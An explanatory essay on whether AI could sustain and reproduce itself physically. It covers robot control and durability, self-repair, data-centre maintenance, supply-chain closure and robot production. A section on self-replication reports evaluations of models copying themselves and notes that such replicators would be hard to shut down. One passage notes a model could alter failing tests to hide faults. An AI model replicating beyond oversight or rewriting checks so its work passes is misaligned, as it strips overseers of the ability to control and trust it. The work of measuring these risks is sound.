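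But "brains" covers several abilities, and skill at mathematics supplies only some of them. A robot also needs fast, precise control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 decisions a second, while the language models tested could make one every few seconds. Even when the simulation was paused to let them think, none of the models could get a fallen humanoid to stand up. When models moved a simulated arm directly, the best completed 5.5% of tasks. A VLA trained for robots did far better with the same kind of arm, so the arm wasn't the problem in this case.

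*VICTR* (2026) found a similar division on real robot arms. GPT-6 Astra planned well, but the bottleneck was still carrying out the movements, which models made for robots did better. Developers can combine the two kinds of model, with a large one choosing what to do and a faster one moving the joints. Williams notes that robots would probably need a small model on board anyway, in case they lost their internet connection.

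Robots can also fail at perception, even when the model controlling them reasons well in words. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models everyday situations first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, which better robot hands wouldn't have prevented. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke mistakes, so this isn't an everyday failure rate.

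Lee's main objections are cost and durability, which these tests don't measure. A robot can pass any of them and still be a bad purchase if, in his example, a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and the owner has to send it back to the factory. Better control software can only partly reduce these problems, for example by moving joints more gently. Lee is less insistent about hands. He says people could get a lot of work from cheap, durable robots with crude hands, perhaps by redesigning the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

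The evidence favours Cotra's view that software explains most of the failures in today's tests. But software good enough to do a job once may not make robots common, because the hardware must also be good enough to make the job worth repeating for years. Cotra allows that robot bodies may be inadequate too, and would like to see measurements of how fast robot hands are improving. She asks whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem is price, which mass production might solve. If not, engineers still lack the know-how.

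### Testing robots with human operators

The most direct way to test whether a robot is limited by its body or by its AI is to have a person control it. Testers could choose jobs that matter for running AI, such as replacing a server or servicing a pump. Skilled people would do these jobs by hand, then by operating a robot remotely, and finally an AI model would control the same robot. Suppose people succeeded in 98% of attempts by hand and 80% through the robot, while the AI succeeded in 40%. The 18-point gap between working by hand and through the robot would be mostly due to the robot's body, and the 40-point gap between the human operators and the AI would be mostly due to the AI.

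Companies already do part of this when they collect training data. Holson describes an operator guiding a robot through a task hundreds of times before a model learns to copy it. So the robot's body can do at least those tasks, including turning a key without any sense of touch, and most of the model's failures at them must come from how it controls the body. But companies choose tasks their operators can manage, so success at them doesn't show that today's robots could maintain a chip factory, even with an expert at the controls.

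A poor result for the operators would be harder to interpret than a good one. Operators see through cameras, can't feel what the robot touches, and may have to cope with a delay or clumsy controls, so they might fail even if the robot's hands were adequate. Testers could check by improving the controls, or by adding touch sensors that let operators feel what the robot is holding. A large improvement from the touch sensors would support Brooks.

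To address Lee's main objection, the trial would have to run for months and record how many hours each robot worked between repairs, what the repairs cost, and how often a person had to step in. Even a perfect score over an afternoon would not be enough.

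## How far can machines repair themselves?

A robot that often breaks down is less of a problem if other machines can mend it. Software already recovers from most of the faults that interrupt it, and damaged robots have learned to walk with a limp. Replacing a broken part is much harder for machines, and people still do almost all of that work.

### Software that recovers from faults

Large training runs are a good test of recovery because they break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta, while training a language model on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and automation handled the rest. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

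That works out at one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. This isn't how long a chip lasts, since the count includes software bugs and faulty network cables, and a restart clears some faults. Any one chip rarely causes trouble, but the chips work in step, so a single failure can stop them all. The problem grows with the size of the cluster:

| Training cluster | Time between interruptions | Average for each GPU |
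|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | One every 5.8 years |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | One every 9.5 years |
| Meta, about 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | One every 3.4 years |
| Estimate cited by Lablup, 100,000 GPUs | 30 minutes | One every 5.7 years |

The second and third rows come from Salpekar and colleagues, and the 2.6-hour figure is calculated assuming eight GPUs per server. Meta made its chips more reliable from the first cluster to the second, partly by removing faulty GPUs quickly. The improvement doesn't seem to have carried over to the largest cluster.

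Restarting 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that can leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. To reduce this loss, Meta divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs. Each group trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the groups regularly combine their results. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted group copies the latest saved state from the others and contributes a zero to the step it missed. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80%.

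Software has also become good at identifying faulty servers. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Chips that produce wrong numbers without crashing are still hard to find. To find them, engineers run the same training steps several times and compare the results, which should be identical on a healthy machine.

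Google now uses AI for some of this diagnosis. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system reduced downtime by 18.3% for GPUs and 16.1% for Google's own AI chips. Most of the downtime remains, probably in large part because a machine with a known fault still has to wait for someone to fix it.

AI can also repair programs, including ones it has written. When Meta prepared programming examples for Llama 3, the model wrote solutions, ran tests on them and revised any that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The model could also change a failing test to suit its program, which is risky in an unsupervised system because it can hide a fault without fixing it. Redwood Research's trials on large software projects showed that agents have improved greatly since then. But a self-repairing AI would need to maintain the software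 that runs it, and OpenAI's agents still failed most complex tasks involving the software that runs the company's models.

### Robots that learn to limp

A robot can't restore a broken leg from a saved copy, but it may be able to find another way to walk. In 2006, researchers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the readings, and searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the result showed which models were wrong. After 16 such movements, the program used the best model to plan a gait.

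Then the robot lost the lower part of one leg. It repeated the process, found that the leg was shorter and planned a new gait. This search was easier than it would be after many real accidents, because the researchers had the program consider only changes in limb size, not in how the limbs were connected.

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues had a six-legged robot adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before any damage occurred, they used a simulation to map the robot's gaits by how much of the time each foot spent on the ground. Five possible values for each of six feet give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the simulation found gaits for about 13,000 of them.

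When damage slowed the robot down, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. It measured the actual speed, then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones. For example, if a gait that relied heavily on the middle left leg failed, the predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg fell too. The robot stopped searching when it found a gait that achieved more than 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait on the map.

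The researchers damaged the robot by shortening one leg, cutting power to one leg, or removing one or two legs. The robot typically needed eight tries and about a minute to find a new gait. A standard gait moved the damaged robot at about 0.04 metres per second, while the new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24. The undamaged robot reached 0.32, so the damaged one kept between half and three-quarters of its original speed. A robot arm with stuck or misaligned joints also learned to reach its target in less than two minutes.

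These results are impressive for their age, but adaptation uses up spare capacity without restoring it. A six-legged robot can still walk after losing a leg, but each further injury leaves it with fewer ways to do so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later method that relies on some of an intact robot's movements still working after damage, which is mainly true of complex robots. Trial and error can also be dangerous. A robot can safely try seven bad gaits in an empty laboratory, but not while carrying a tray of silicon wafers.

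### Robots that replace their own parts

*Robot Metabolism*, a Columbia University paper by Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), demonstrated something closer to repair. Its robots consist of identical motorised bars, each 28 cm long, with batteries inside and magnets at both ends. Six bars can form a pyramid that moves by toppling over. Adding a seventh bar as a walking stick made the pyramid about two-thirds faster on a slope.

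When a bar's battery runs low, the bar contracts, withdraws its magnets and drops off the robot. In one experiment, the pyramid attached itself to a spare bar, shed its dead walking stick and toppled twice to get into position. It then picked up the spare and used it to walk. This took about six minutes.

However, a person with a keyboard controlled the bars in all the physical experiments, so these demonstrated suitable hardware rather than self-repair. The bars could exchange a dead part for a good one, but they didn't locate the spare or plan the sequence. The repair also needed a sloping floor. In a separate test of recovery after a 30 cm fall, several attempts failed, sometimes because bars had rolled away.

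Building a robot from identical parts makes them easy to replace but limits what the robot can do. These bars can't repair a motor inside another bar, and joints between more than four of them tend to fail. People built each bar from over $200 worth of materials. A robot with fingers precise enough to service a pump would have many more kinds of part, and another robot would have to be able to reach and remove each one.

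Self-healing materials could avoid some of these repairs. Yamakawa lists them among the technologies for self-sustaining AI, along with small repair robots. Engineers have made plastics that seal small cracks, but this doesn't rebuild a worn gear or a burnt-out chip. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says he doesn't think anyone knows how to use ordinary manufacturing to make something that heals like a cut finger. He suggests that matching the body might require a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

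### Who repairs a data centre?

Data centres should be among the easier places for robots to do repairs, since they have level floors and thousands of identical machines. Operators also have a strong reason to automate repairs, because Microsoft reports that the usual approach requires many technicians and that a repair can take from hours to days. Its researchers are developing robots that handle network cables and clean optical fibres, with the eventual goal of "self-maintaining datacenters".

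Meta has gone further in testing robots at working sites. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on interviews by WIRED, describes two robots, each with two arms, that have practised swapping cables in Iowa since June 2025. They are still slower than technicians and work under supervision. Other machines press power buttons or push loose components back into place, and several sites use robots to move server racks and track inventory.

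People do the work these robots can't. Some inventory robots struggle at corners and around cables, and their cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Workers carry some robots between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, a recent generation of AI hardware. The company is also training thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year, which suggests it doesn't expect to do without them soon.

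A Meta worker said that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles. A data centre without people would also need machines to do the rest. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said there had been many pilots but "no provable working solution". The robot dogs that AI companies are buying mainly do patrols and video surveillance rather than repairs, according to Fortune (2026).

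Companies can make repairs easier by redesigning the equipment. Robotics & Automation News reports that SoftBank, a Japanese technology company, has developed a server rack without cables so that robots can pull out a faulty unit and insert another. The rack applies Lee's idea of giving the world's machines bigger knobs to a data centre. This design could let fairly clumsy robots do useful repairs, though companies would first have to replace their existing racks.

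Another option is not to repair anything. Microsoft kept a sealed data centre on the seabed for two years. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, and software moved their work to healthy machines. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) warns that failures would accumulate over longer periods and probably make such a centre worse than one on land. But at the rate Microsoft saw, about 2.5% of servers would have failed after five years, which many owners would accept.

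The warning is more serious for AI hardware, which fails more often. *ReviveMoE* gives monthly failure rates of 2–5%. If sealing cut those rates to one-eighth, as it did for Microsoft's servers, and every failure were permanent, between 14% and 31% of the servers would be out of use after five years. The centre could still do a great deal of work, but eventually all its machines would need replacing.

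Repair robots break down too. Turyshev's design for an orbital data centre calls for critical robots to be available about 99.95% of the time, which allows 4.4 hours of downtime a year. He proposes robots with overlapping reach, so that one can get to another, but he lists "robots that can recover other robots" among the technologies that engineers still have to develop. Maintenance equipment, spare units and a reserve section make up roughly a fifth of the station's planned mass. People would still handle the cases the robots couldn't.

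### When can a robot population sustain itself?

Suppose that robots do all the repairs and also build their own replacements. They can keep their numbers steady only if this takes less labour than they can supply. Let L be the number of hours a robot works before it wears out, r the hours of robot labour spent on repairing it for each hour it works, and B the hours of robot labour needed to build a replacement. Over its life, the robot supplies L hours and uses up rL + B. The population can sustain itself if

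rL + B < L,

or, after dividing both sides by L,

r + B/L < 1.

The remaining share of the robots' time, 1 − r − B/L, is available for other work, such as maintaining power stations and buildings. If that work would keep W robots fully busy, the total population has to be W / (1 − r − B/L).

The numbers in the table are invented. Each robot breaks down every 100 hours of work, or about once a week. Building a new one takes 2,000 hours of robot labour, including all the work of making its parts.

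| Invented case | Repair time per breakdown | Working life | r + B/L | Robots needed to free 1,000 for other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repairs | 10 hours | 5,000 hours | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Quick repairs, longer life | 10 hours | 20,000 hours | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 1,250 |
| Slow repairs | 50 hours | 5,000 hours | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 10,000 |
| Very slow repairs | 70 hours | 5,000 hours | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | Impossible |
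| Scrapped at first breakdown | None | 100 hours | 0 + 20 = 20 | Impossible |

Weekly breakdowns are sustainable in the first two cases but not in the last two, so the time a repair takes is as important as the number of breakdowns. A 10-hour repair would take 50 hours if robots worked at a fifth of a technician's speed, or an average of 50 hours if only one attempt in five succeeded. Near the limit, small changes have large effects. Repairs take 20 hours longer in the very slow case than in the slow case, which is enough to make the population shrink instead of supporting some other work.

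Nobody seems to have published values of r or B for robots that maintain each other, because no such population exists. B is especially uncertain, since it depends on how much of the supply chain the robots have to run. The condition also describes an average, so a population that met it could still fail if a faulty software update disabled every robot at once, leaving none to do the repairs. Turyshev's design guards against this by using different kinds of controller and limiting how far an update can spread.

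### Are fragile robots useless?

Lee uses his example of the worn elbow motor to argue that fragile robots aren't economically viable. But he concedes to Cotra that if AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could manage with ones that fail weekly and "just constantly repair or replace them".

The condition r + B/L < 1 doesn't depend on population size. A thousand robots that each need more than an hour of labour per hour of work will die out, just as a million would. A small population may be worse off, because a motor factory needs a minimum number of workers however few motors it makes, which raises the labour needed to build each robot. Lee's concession is right if the thousand robots can draw on a large stock of spares, or if somebody else provides their upkeep. Otherwise, they would need quick repairs and replacements that take little labour to build.

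His original argument also combines cost with survival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot with quick repairs from the table costs $100,000 and each repair costs $1,000. Over 5,000 hours, the purchase price works out to $20 an hour and repairs add $10, for a total of $30. A company that can hire an equally fast person for $25 an hour won't buy the robot. Yet a population of these robots could sustain itself with half its time left over, and an AI with no human workers to hire wouldn't compare the robots' cost with people's wages.

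So Lee's argument about fragile robots doesn't rule out self-sufficient AI, but fragility could delay it considerably. Companies have to build the robots while they can still hire people, and they won't build millions of machines that cost more than the workers they replace.

He also doesn't think a thousand bodies would be enough. He estimates that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people to do its physical work, because the jobs are so varied and scattered. If a machine in a Chilean mine breaks, somebody has to be at that mine to fix it. Scattered work makes repairs slower for robots too, since 40 hours of travel turns a 10-hour repair into a 50-hour one. Cotra also expects a reasonably large AI civilisation to need millions of bodies, although she thinks robots could supply nearly all of them. If they did, quick local repairs would be essential.

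### How human healing compares

Someone who breaks a leg can start using crutches the same day, and the bone heals over several weeks while a doctor makes sure it sets straight. Cully's robot found its new gait in about a minute, faster than most people learn to use crutches, but its leg would never have healed.

People can't repair everything either. Adults don't regrow lost teeth or limbs, and many illnesses would kill them without medical care. In rich countries, roughly one worker in ten is employed in health or social care, so r is roughly 0.1 for people. If raising and teaching a child takes 25,000 hours of adults' time, and the child grows up to work for 80,000 hours, then B/L is about 0.3, and people spend around 40% of their labour on maintaining and replacing themselves. That isn't much less than the 50% spent by the invented robots with quick repairs.

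This comparison is loose, because parents do much of that work outside their jobs and the hours are guesses. It also leaves out the biggest human advantage, that most healing takes no labour. The body renews its skin, blood and bone from ordinary food, while a robot with a worn bearing needs a replacement made in a factory.

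## What would AI need in order to reproduce itself?

Even a machine that is repaired eventually wears out and has to be replaced. An AI system can in one sense replace itself by copying its program onto another computer, which may take only minutes, but building another computer currently depends on a large part of the world economy.

### Copying the program

Copying a model's file costs little and produces an exact copy, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes. Replicating without human help is harder, because the AI has to obtain its own file, gain access to a computer, start the copy and keep it running. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released *RepliBench*, which tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families. It concluded that the five models tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that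 they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions, it did so in nine families. This scoring is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten.

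The newest official results come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 task families in the institute's RepliBench tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, because the tasks are simplified and the models did worse at the later stages. A model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute also warns on its *RepliBench* page that passing every component task wouldn't prove that a model could do the whole sequence.

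The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models have since replicated from end to end in Anthropic's simplified tests, according to Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). These tests left out some security steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Models small enough for cheap household devices can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Replicators of this kind might take days to double in number, but they would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off.

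*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, calls the evidence on autonomous replication conflicting. It relies on two studies from 2025, one of them RepliBench, so its verdict is out of date for current models. But it points out that neither showed a model replicating for long against realistic obstacles, and Anthropic's simplified tests don't show that either.

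Even a perfect software replicator wouldn't add any hardware, because its copies would run on computers that already exist. A program that began on one device and doubled every three days would fill a billion devices in 90 days. If those were all the devices available, it would then stop spreading. If people also stopped making devices, the copies would disappear as the old devices wore out.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

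A computer and its operating system do the work of copying a file, so the file doesn't really copy itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example to introduce a stricter problem that the mathematician John von Neumann worked on in the late 1940s. He wanted to know how a machine could build another machine that is as complicated as itself and can also build the next one.

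In von Neumann's design, a machine reproduces by using a description of itself in two ways. It follows the description as instructions for building the new machine, and it also copies the description without interpreting it, as a photocopier does with a page. Because the description is copied this way, it doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would in turn have to include another description, and so on without end.

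His design has a builder, A, which makes whatever a description specifies, and a copier, B, which duplicates any description. A controller, C, runs the builder and the copier in the right order and attaches the new description to the new machine. If φ(X) stands for the description of X, the complete machine is

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C).

The builder reads the description φ(A + B + C) and makes a new builder, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, so the description doesn't have to describe itself. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now repeat the process.

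Living cells work in much the same way, although von Neumann gave his account before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Some of a cell's machinery follows the instructions in its genes to make proteins, while other machinery copies the DNA without carrying out those instructions. An error in the copied DNA passes to the cell's descendants, creating variation that natural selection can act on. Exact copies of an AI model's file have no such variation, so they share any flaw in the original and, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out, they don't evolve.

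AI systems already have a good copier and a promising controller, and companies keep much of the description in design files and software. AI systems mostly lack the builder. Von Neumann's argument doesn't help much with this, because he solved the logical problem of self-reproduction without asking where the parts would come from. In his first version, the machine floated among ready-made parts and only had to pick them up.

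### How much can a machine supply for itself?

Closure describes how far a system has solved that supply problem, and it has to cover several things:

- Parts: the share of its components that the system can make.
- Materials: the share of its raw materials that it can dig up and refine, including acids, lubricants and anything else it uses up along the way.
- Energy: the share of the power it can provide for its own work and for building its successor, which will need a power supply too.
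- Information: the share of the necessary designs, machine settings and skills that it has, including the skills to deal with faults.

A standard of self-reproduction that allowed no outside supplies would rule out all life. Every known organism takes in building blocks and energy, and people also need vitamins that their bodies can't make in sufficient amounts. Engineers borrow the word "vitamins" for the parts that a self-replicating machine has to import. For AI, it matters whether the imports are found in nature, like sunlight and rock, or are made only by people.

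In the summer of 1980, NASA brought engineers and academics together to study a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. They imagined landing a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and a chemical plant would separate its elements with hydrofluoric acid, which it would have to recycle because the Moon has little fluorine. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. The team sketched a unit for making computer chips but thought it might be more practical to send chips from Earth. The team hoped the factory could copy itself in a year, but NASA never built it.

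Suppose a factory of this size could make 96% of its own mass. Each copy would still need 4 tonnes of imported parts. After n doublings, one factory has produced 2ⁿ − 1 new ones, so if c is the closure by mass, the imports come to

100 × (1 − c) × (2ⁿ − 1) tonnes.

Ten doublings at 96% closure need 100 × 0.04 × 1,023, or about 4,100 tonnes.

| Closure by mass | Imports for each new factory | Imports for ten doublings |
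|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes |
| 100% | None | None |

A space agency might be delighted with a lunar factory that could make 96% of each copy's mass, since 4,092 tonnes of imports would yield more than 100,000 tonnes of factories. But if every imported part was essential and nobody sent them, the factory couldn't copy itself at all. A limited supply would also stop the doubling, since the tenth doubling alone needs 2,048 tonnes, half the total. If Earth could send only 40 tonnes a year, the Moon could gain at most ten factories a year, however many it already had.

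Measuring by mass also overstates how close a machine is to copying itself, because the lightest parts are often the hardest to make. The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, designed a cheap 3D printer that could print parts for another printer. By 2008, one had printed a set of parts for a working copy. A RepRap can make its own brackets, gears and other plastic pieces, which are roughly half its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. It can't make its motors, metal rods, circuit boards or chips, or the plastic it prints with. It can't assemble a copy either, so a person has to do most of the building.

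A recent proposal for a self-reproducing machine shop, which its designer calls an Autofac, goes much further. It would be a metal box about a metre across, containing robot arms and small machine tools, and run by an AI model in a distant data centre. A machine shop can make any of its own metal parts, given steel, time and a machinist, and the designer thinks AI can now do the machinist's job. The box would build a 50 kg copy of itself in about five weeks from 60 kg of steel castings, electronics and other supplies.

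The designer estimates that steel makes up 92% of the supplies by weight, lubricants and cutting fluid 6%, and everything else 2%. But that 2% includes the electronics, so each new box needs chips that no box can make. The designer's long-term plan calls for a billion boxes on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, which would need nearly as many sets of electronics as phone makers use in a year. The boxes also depend on a data centre that they can't build, so they could reproduce the machines an AI uses for physical work but not the computers it runs on.

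Critics have also raised problems with the metalwork. Cutting tools wear out, and modern ones often contain tungsten carbide, which the box couldn't make. The designer would use hardened steel tools instead, which the box could sharpen and reharden. This would raise closure but slow the work, since manufacturers switched to carbide partly because it cuts faster. Critics also object that each generation might be slightly less accurate than the last. The designer has a better answer to this objection, because toolmakers had worked out by about 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones.

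Nobody has built an Autofac, and even in ordinary machining the last few tasks can take a lot of human labour. One of the critics worked for a company that had tried for more than a decade to fully automate its production. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to attend to them.

### From quartz to a working data centre

The smallest technological system known to reproduce itself is the entire economy, as the Autofac's designer concedes. The AI production chain shows why a smaller one is so hard to find.

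Chipmaking starts with quartz, which furnaces turn into crude silicon. Chemical plants purify the silicon until almost no foreign atoms remain. Other companies melt it in crucibles, pull out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers. The crucibles are made of exceptionally pure quartz, much of which comes from one small district in North Carolina.

A chip factory takes about three months to make chips on a silicon wafer. In hundreds of steps, its machines add thin layers of material, print patterns on them with light and etch away what the patterns don't cover. The machines that print the finest patterns come from one Dutch company, ASML, and each contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Other factories cut up the wafers, join the chips to memory and mount them in servers.

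The servers need a building, cooling equipment and electricity, and the electricity requires power stations, transformers and cables. Robots need motors, magnets, gearboxes, bearings and batteries. Both the robots and the power stations contain chips, so the dependencies are circular, and a failure almost anywhere would eventually stop the whole system.

An AI population could try to reduce the amount of industry it must reproduce by using simpler chips. Older designs need less specialized machines, so they would raise closure, the share of its own parts and equipment that the population can make. But they do less computing per unit of electricity, so the AIs would need more chips and more power stations to do the same amount of thinking.

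Another approach is to replace workers with robots, job by job, in the existing economy. The economy already makes all its own parts, so robots would only have to supply the labour and know-how that now come from people. In Cotra and Lee's debate, the moderator Clara Collier asked how this could work for the thousands of components far upstream of the chips, where nobody has much incentive to automate any particular job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. She compares them with language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

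If robots learned in this way, nobody would need to write a separate program for every job in a valve factory. But robots have much less data to learn from, and they are still poor at applying what they learn to new tasks. Cotra's comparison shows how the obscure parts of the chain could be automated, but not that this will happen soon.

Yamakawa concluded that AI could take more than a century to become completely self-sufficient at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten this a great deal. His estimate depends heavily on the scale he gave the chatbots that rated the difficulty of each technology. The top rating meant that a problem might take over a century, so any technology with that rating automatically got an estimate that long.

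### How automated are chip factories?

Chip factories still need many people, even though machines already do much of the work. In modern fabs, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed pods of wafers from one machine to the next, and people rarely touch a wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, many of whom design processes, investigate defects and keep the machines running.

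Self-sufficiency depends on how much a chip fab would produce without its staff, and nobody seems to have published a figure for that. Cotra considers TSMC's current level of automation an open question that someone should research. Lee guesses that fabs have already automated most routine tasks but still need people to fix machines when they break. If Lee is right, a fab could run for hours with almost no human intervention and still fail within days or weeks of losing its engineers.

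The two also discussed whether companies have enough reason to automate the rest. Lee doubted that saving some salaries would be hugely profitable if the fabs ran no faster. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily supply, and Collier added that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to expand US production. Lee agreed that building more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the real shortage is of expertise that Taiwanese engineers find hard to write down.

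### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee's suspicion leads him to an objection about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and don't put into manuals. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know specific things, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular defect. In von Neumann's terms, the description is incomplete, so even a perfect builder couldn't follow it.

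TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that chipmaking does depend on this knowledge, but that it can be transferred. In 2023 the company postponed production at its first factory there, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The factory began making advanced chips in late 2024. The transfer took years rather than decades, but TSMC had experts to send, whereas in Lee's story none are left.

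Cotra replies that she expects companies to train AI systems on the work itself, because automating a Taiwanese engineer's job would be profitable. The AIs would then have learned the settings before anyone disappeared. She also expects future AIs to be much better at learning unfamiliar jobs. They could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve through trial and error.

Her first reply largely answers Lee's story where companies do this training. Lee allows that, by the time the experts disappeared, some AI might already have the information the others need. But the reply is weaker for the obscure suppliers that Collier asked about. If nobody trains an AI at the only factory that makes a certain seal or chemical, the whole supply chain could still depend on a few people there.

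The AIs would then have to rely on trial and error, which intelligence can only partly speed up. If a fault shows up only in finished chips, each attempt to fix it takes about three months, so twenty attempts in a row would take five years, however quickly the AI thought between them. But a clever AI could test many settings at once, measure the wafers partway through, or work out the cause after three attempts instead of twenty. Given Cotra's second reply, decades therefore seem too long for any one problem, but many such problems at once in factories that supply each other could still stop production for a long time.

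### A microscopic route

AI might also avoid most of this chain by using much smaller machines. Bacteria show that a self-replicating system doesn't need mines, fabs or power stations. Some can copy themselves in about an hour from sugar and simple salts, and others live on light, air, water and minerals. They come much closer to full closure than any machine people have made, because they can build almost every part they need from common chemicals.

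In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and copy themselves within hours, using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. In the debate, she describes a possible route to this, in which superintelligent systems in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research until they have developed small, partly biological machines that replicate. AI could then become self-sufficient before there were enough humanoid robots to run the existing economy.

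Bacteria show that microscopic replication is possible, but not that it could support an AI. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs, which hold roughly 1.2 megabytes of information. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is nearly a million times larger. To carry a model that size, microscopic machines would have to store information differently or divide it among many cells. But they might not need to carry the whole model. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte and doesn't contain what an adult knows, but it helps build a brain that can learn.

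Biologists are also far from understanding the machinery. In 2016, researchers made a bacterium with only 473 genes, but they didn't know what 149 of them did. They also had to put the synthetic genome into an existing cell, which supplied the builder that von Neumann's design requires. In 2021, another group found that clusters of frog cells could push loose cells together into new clusters that did the same. An AI program found a shape that let this continue for more generations, but the researchers had to supply the loose cells, much like the floating parts in von Neumann's first version.

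These experiments are too different from a self-sustaining AI to show how much work remains. Forecasters can measure progress on the route through ordinary robots by how many robots companies make, how often the robots fail and what they cost. They have no comparable trend to extend for the microscopic route, where a few discoveries might remove most of the difficulty or reveal more of it.

Cotra therefore finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this route. Lee thinks sufficiently intelligent AIs would probably find some solution, but it might take decades to develop. They disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best human scientists could invent radically new technology. AI recently solved a famous mathematics problem decades before experts expected, which gives some support to Cotra's view. But designing a new kind of cell, unlike proving a theorem,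 requires laboratory experiments, and an AI would have to wait for each version to grow, find out why it died and try again.

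## How fast could robots multiply once they were capable?

Robots that could do every job in a chip factory would change little if only a few thousand existed. How soon there are enough depends on how fast factories can raise their output and, later, on how much robots can contribute to building more robots.

### How many robots do companies make now?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots companies made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

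| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoids will keep doubling every six months. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than going from half a million to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The market research firm IDC (2026) estimates that more than 85% of deployments are in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

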